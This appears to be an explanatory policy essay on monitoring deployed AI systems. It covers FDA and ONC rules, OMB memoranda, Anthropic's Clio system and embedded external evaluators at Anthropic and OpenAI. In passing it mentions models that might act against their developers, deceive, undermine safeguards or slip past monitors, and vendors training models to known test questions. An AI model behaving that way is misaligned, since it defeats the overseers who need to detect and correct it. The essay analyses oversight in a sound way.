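The FDA encourages makers of AI devices to measure performance in use but has no general rule that requires it. Makers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and makers must also report certain malfunctions. Reporting works best when someone can connect the harm to the device, which is unlikely with a silent failure such as a sepsis alert that never appears.

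In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how companies and hospitals should measure AI devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift. The request created no new duties. The agency also lets a maker get advance approval for specified future changes to a device if it submits a plan for making and testing them. Hospitals could benefit from these plans because they describe likely updates before they happen, but the plans aren't meant to detect when an unchanged model gets worse.

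Many hospital prediction models never go through FDA review, so ONC's HTI-1 rule matters more for them. It requires developers of certified health record software to tell users about the prediction tools they supply, such as how each tool was developed and tested. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing this requirement, which would again leave hospitals dependent on what vendors choose to disclose.

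Federal agencies have clearer instructions for the AI they use. A memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21 of April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them afterwards and stop using any that don't meet the minimum practices, unless a senior official grants a waiver. They had until April 2026 to comply. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to write contracts that allow this monitoring. The VA's risk score for veterans probably counts as high-impact, so the VA should have to monitor it. A private hospital with a similar score has no such general duty.

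### Vendors' reasons for keeping information back

Vendors have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind the company's safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Protecting users' privacy is a third reason, but it also slowed Anthropic's own diagnosis of its server faults in 2025.

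These reasons are stronger for some of the things a deployer might ask for than for others. A competitor with the weights could copy a model, and a stranger with a conversation log could learn about a patient's illness. But a competitor or criminal would probably gain little from knowing that a vendor replaced a model on 10 March. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a weak reason for not announcing updates, though a vendor may reasonably refuse to describe how it made the new version.

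Customers can also do a good deal of monitoring inside their own networks, as the hospitals in the FAMOS trial did. A company that rents a language model can send every request through its own server and store the prompt, the answer, the time and the model version the vendor reports. This gives it a complete record of its own use without the vendor's help. It still can't see instructions the vendor has added or which machine produced an answer, and it becomes responsible for protecting the sensitive text it stores.

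### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in 2024.

1. A language model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as the topic and the language.

2. The system groups conversations with similar descriptions.

3. A language model gives each group a title and a short summary, with instructions to leave out private details.

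4. The system arranges the groups from general to specific and discards those with too few users or conversations. Analysts see the remaining groups, not the conversations.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. They then used it on a million real conversations. Clio also helped Anthropic find coordinated misuse, such as a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. This kind of misuse is easier to recognise from many similar conversations than from any one of them.

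The rule that protects people in small groups also hides rare faults. Suppose the system discards any group with fewer than 100 conversations, and the model gives 60 people the same dangerous advice about a drug. Those conversations would end up in a broader group about medicines, whose summary might not mention the advice. Topics are also easier to extract than errors, because a system that sorts conversations by subject treats one with a wrong dose much like one with the right dose. Clio is therefore better at showing what people use a model for than whether its answers are correct.

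Outsiders also see only the results that Anthropic decides to publish. The method is less restricted, so a hospital could apply it to its own stored conversations and find out, for example, that doctors had begun using a note-writing tool for treatment advice.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that outside evaluators want to protect their tests, just as model owners want to protect their models. If the vendor sees the questions in advance, it can train the model to answer them, and a good score then means little. The paper considers cryptographic and hardware-based solutions. In a hardware solution, the vendor and the evaluator could each load encrypted material into a sealed part of a processor, which would run the test and release only the score. This would suit a fixed test with a numerical result, but it would be much less useful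 for an investigation like METR's into the Hugging Face break-in, where the investigators didn't know at the start what they needed to look for.

### Evaluators inside the company

For open-ended investigations, vendors have begun to let selected outsiders work inside the company. Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo points out that the Hugging Face break-in came from a much earlier stage of development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model runs, and an outsider who can only send prompts to the model can't check that. Apollo has an interest in the outcome,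 since OpenAI later chose it as an evaluator, but the July incident supports its argument.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such arrangements in September 2026. The terms they announced in October and November differ considerably.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff; other evaluators get less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they see | Internal tools, with access similar to an employee's | Material agreed for each assessment, such as training data, code and monitoring systems |
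| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have more limited rights to publish than METR does.

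Even narrow powers of redaction can keep important evidence out of a public report. METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

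METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It did so, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't weigh the missing evidence themselves. This is a serious limitation because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

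Redactions mattered less in METR's earlier study of four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference. The earlier report dealt with the risk that agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes, and a competitor would find details of how Anthropic speeds up its research far more valuable.

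OpenAI's programme involves more organisations and gives each a narrower task. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run.

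Goodfire will analyse the internal activity of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but advising OpenAI is not the same as reporting on it publicly.

Critics say that none of this amounts to the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Talking to employees matters because they can tell an outsider which questions to ask. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to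 inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter employees who have something uncomfortable to say.

Apollo's agreement also limits what it can publish from what people tell it. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, and it makes access to records more useful to Apollo than access to people.

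OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. As a further safeguard, Apollo can tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions.

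Delays are easier to defend than redactions if they are short. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September, which included time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers have long given companies time to repair a weakness before publishing it, because attackers read the reports too. But customers could protect themselves from a fault such as wrong medical advice if they knew about it, so every week of delay exposes more of them to harm.

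OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they will offer little help to a hospital or bank that suspects the service it rents has changed. Embedded evaluators could help such customers if they also examined the vendor's live service. They could check whether the vendor announces updates, whether its monitors cover every server, and how long it takes to respond to complaints. Most of these findings would reveal nothing about how to build a model, so the vendor would have little reason to redact them.
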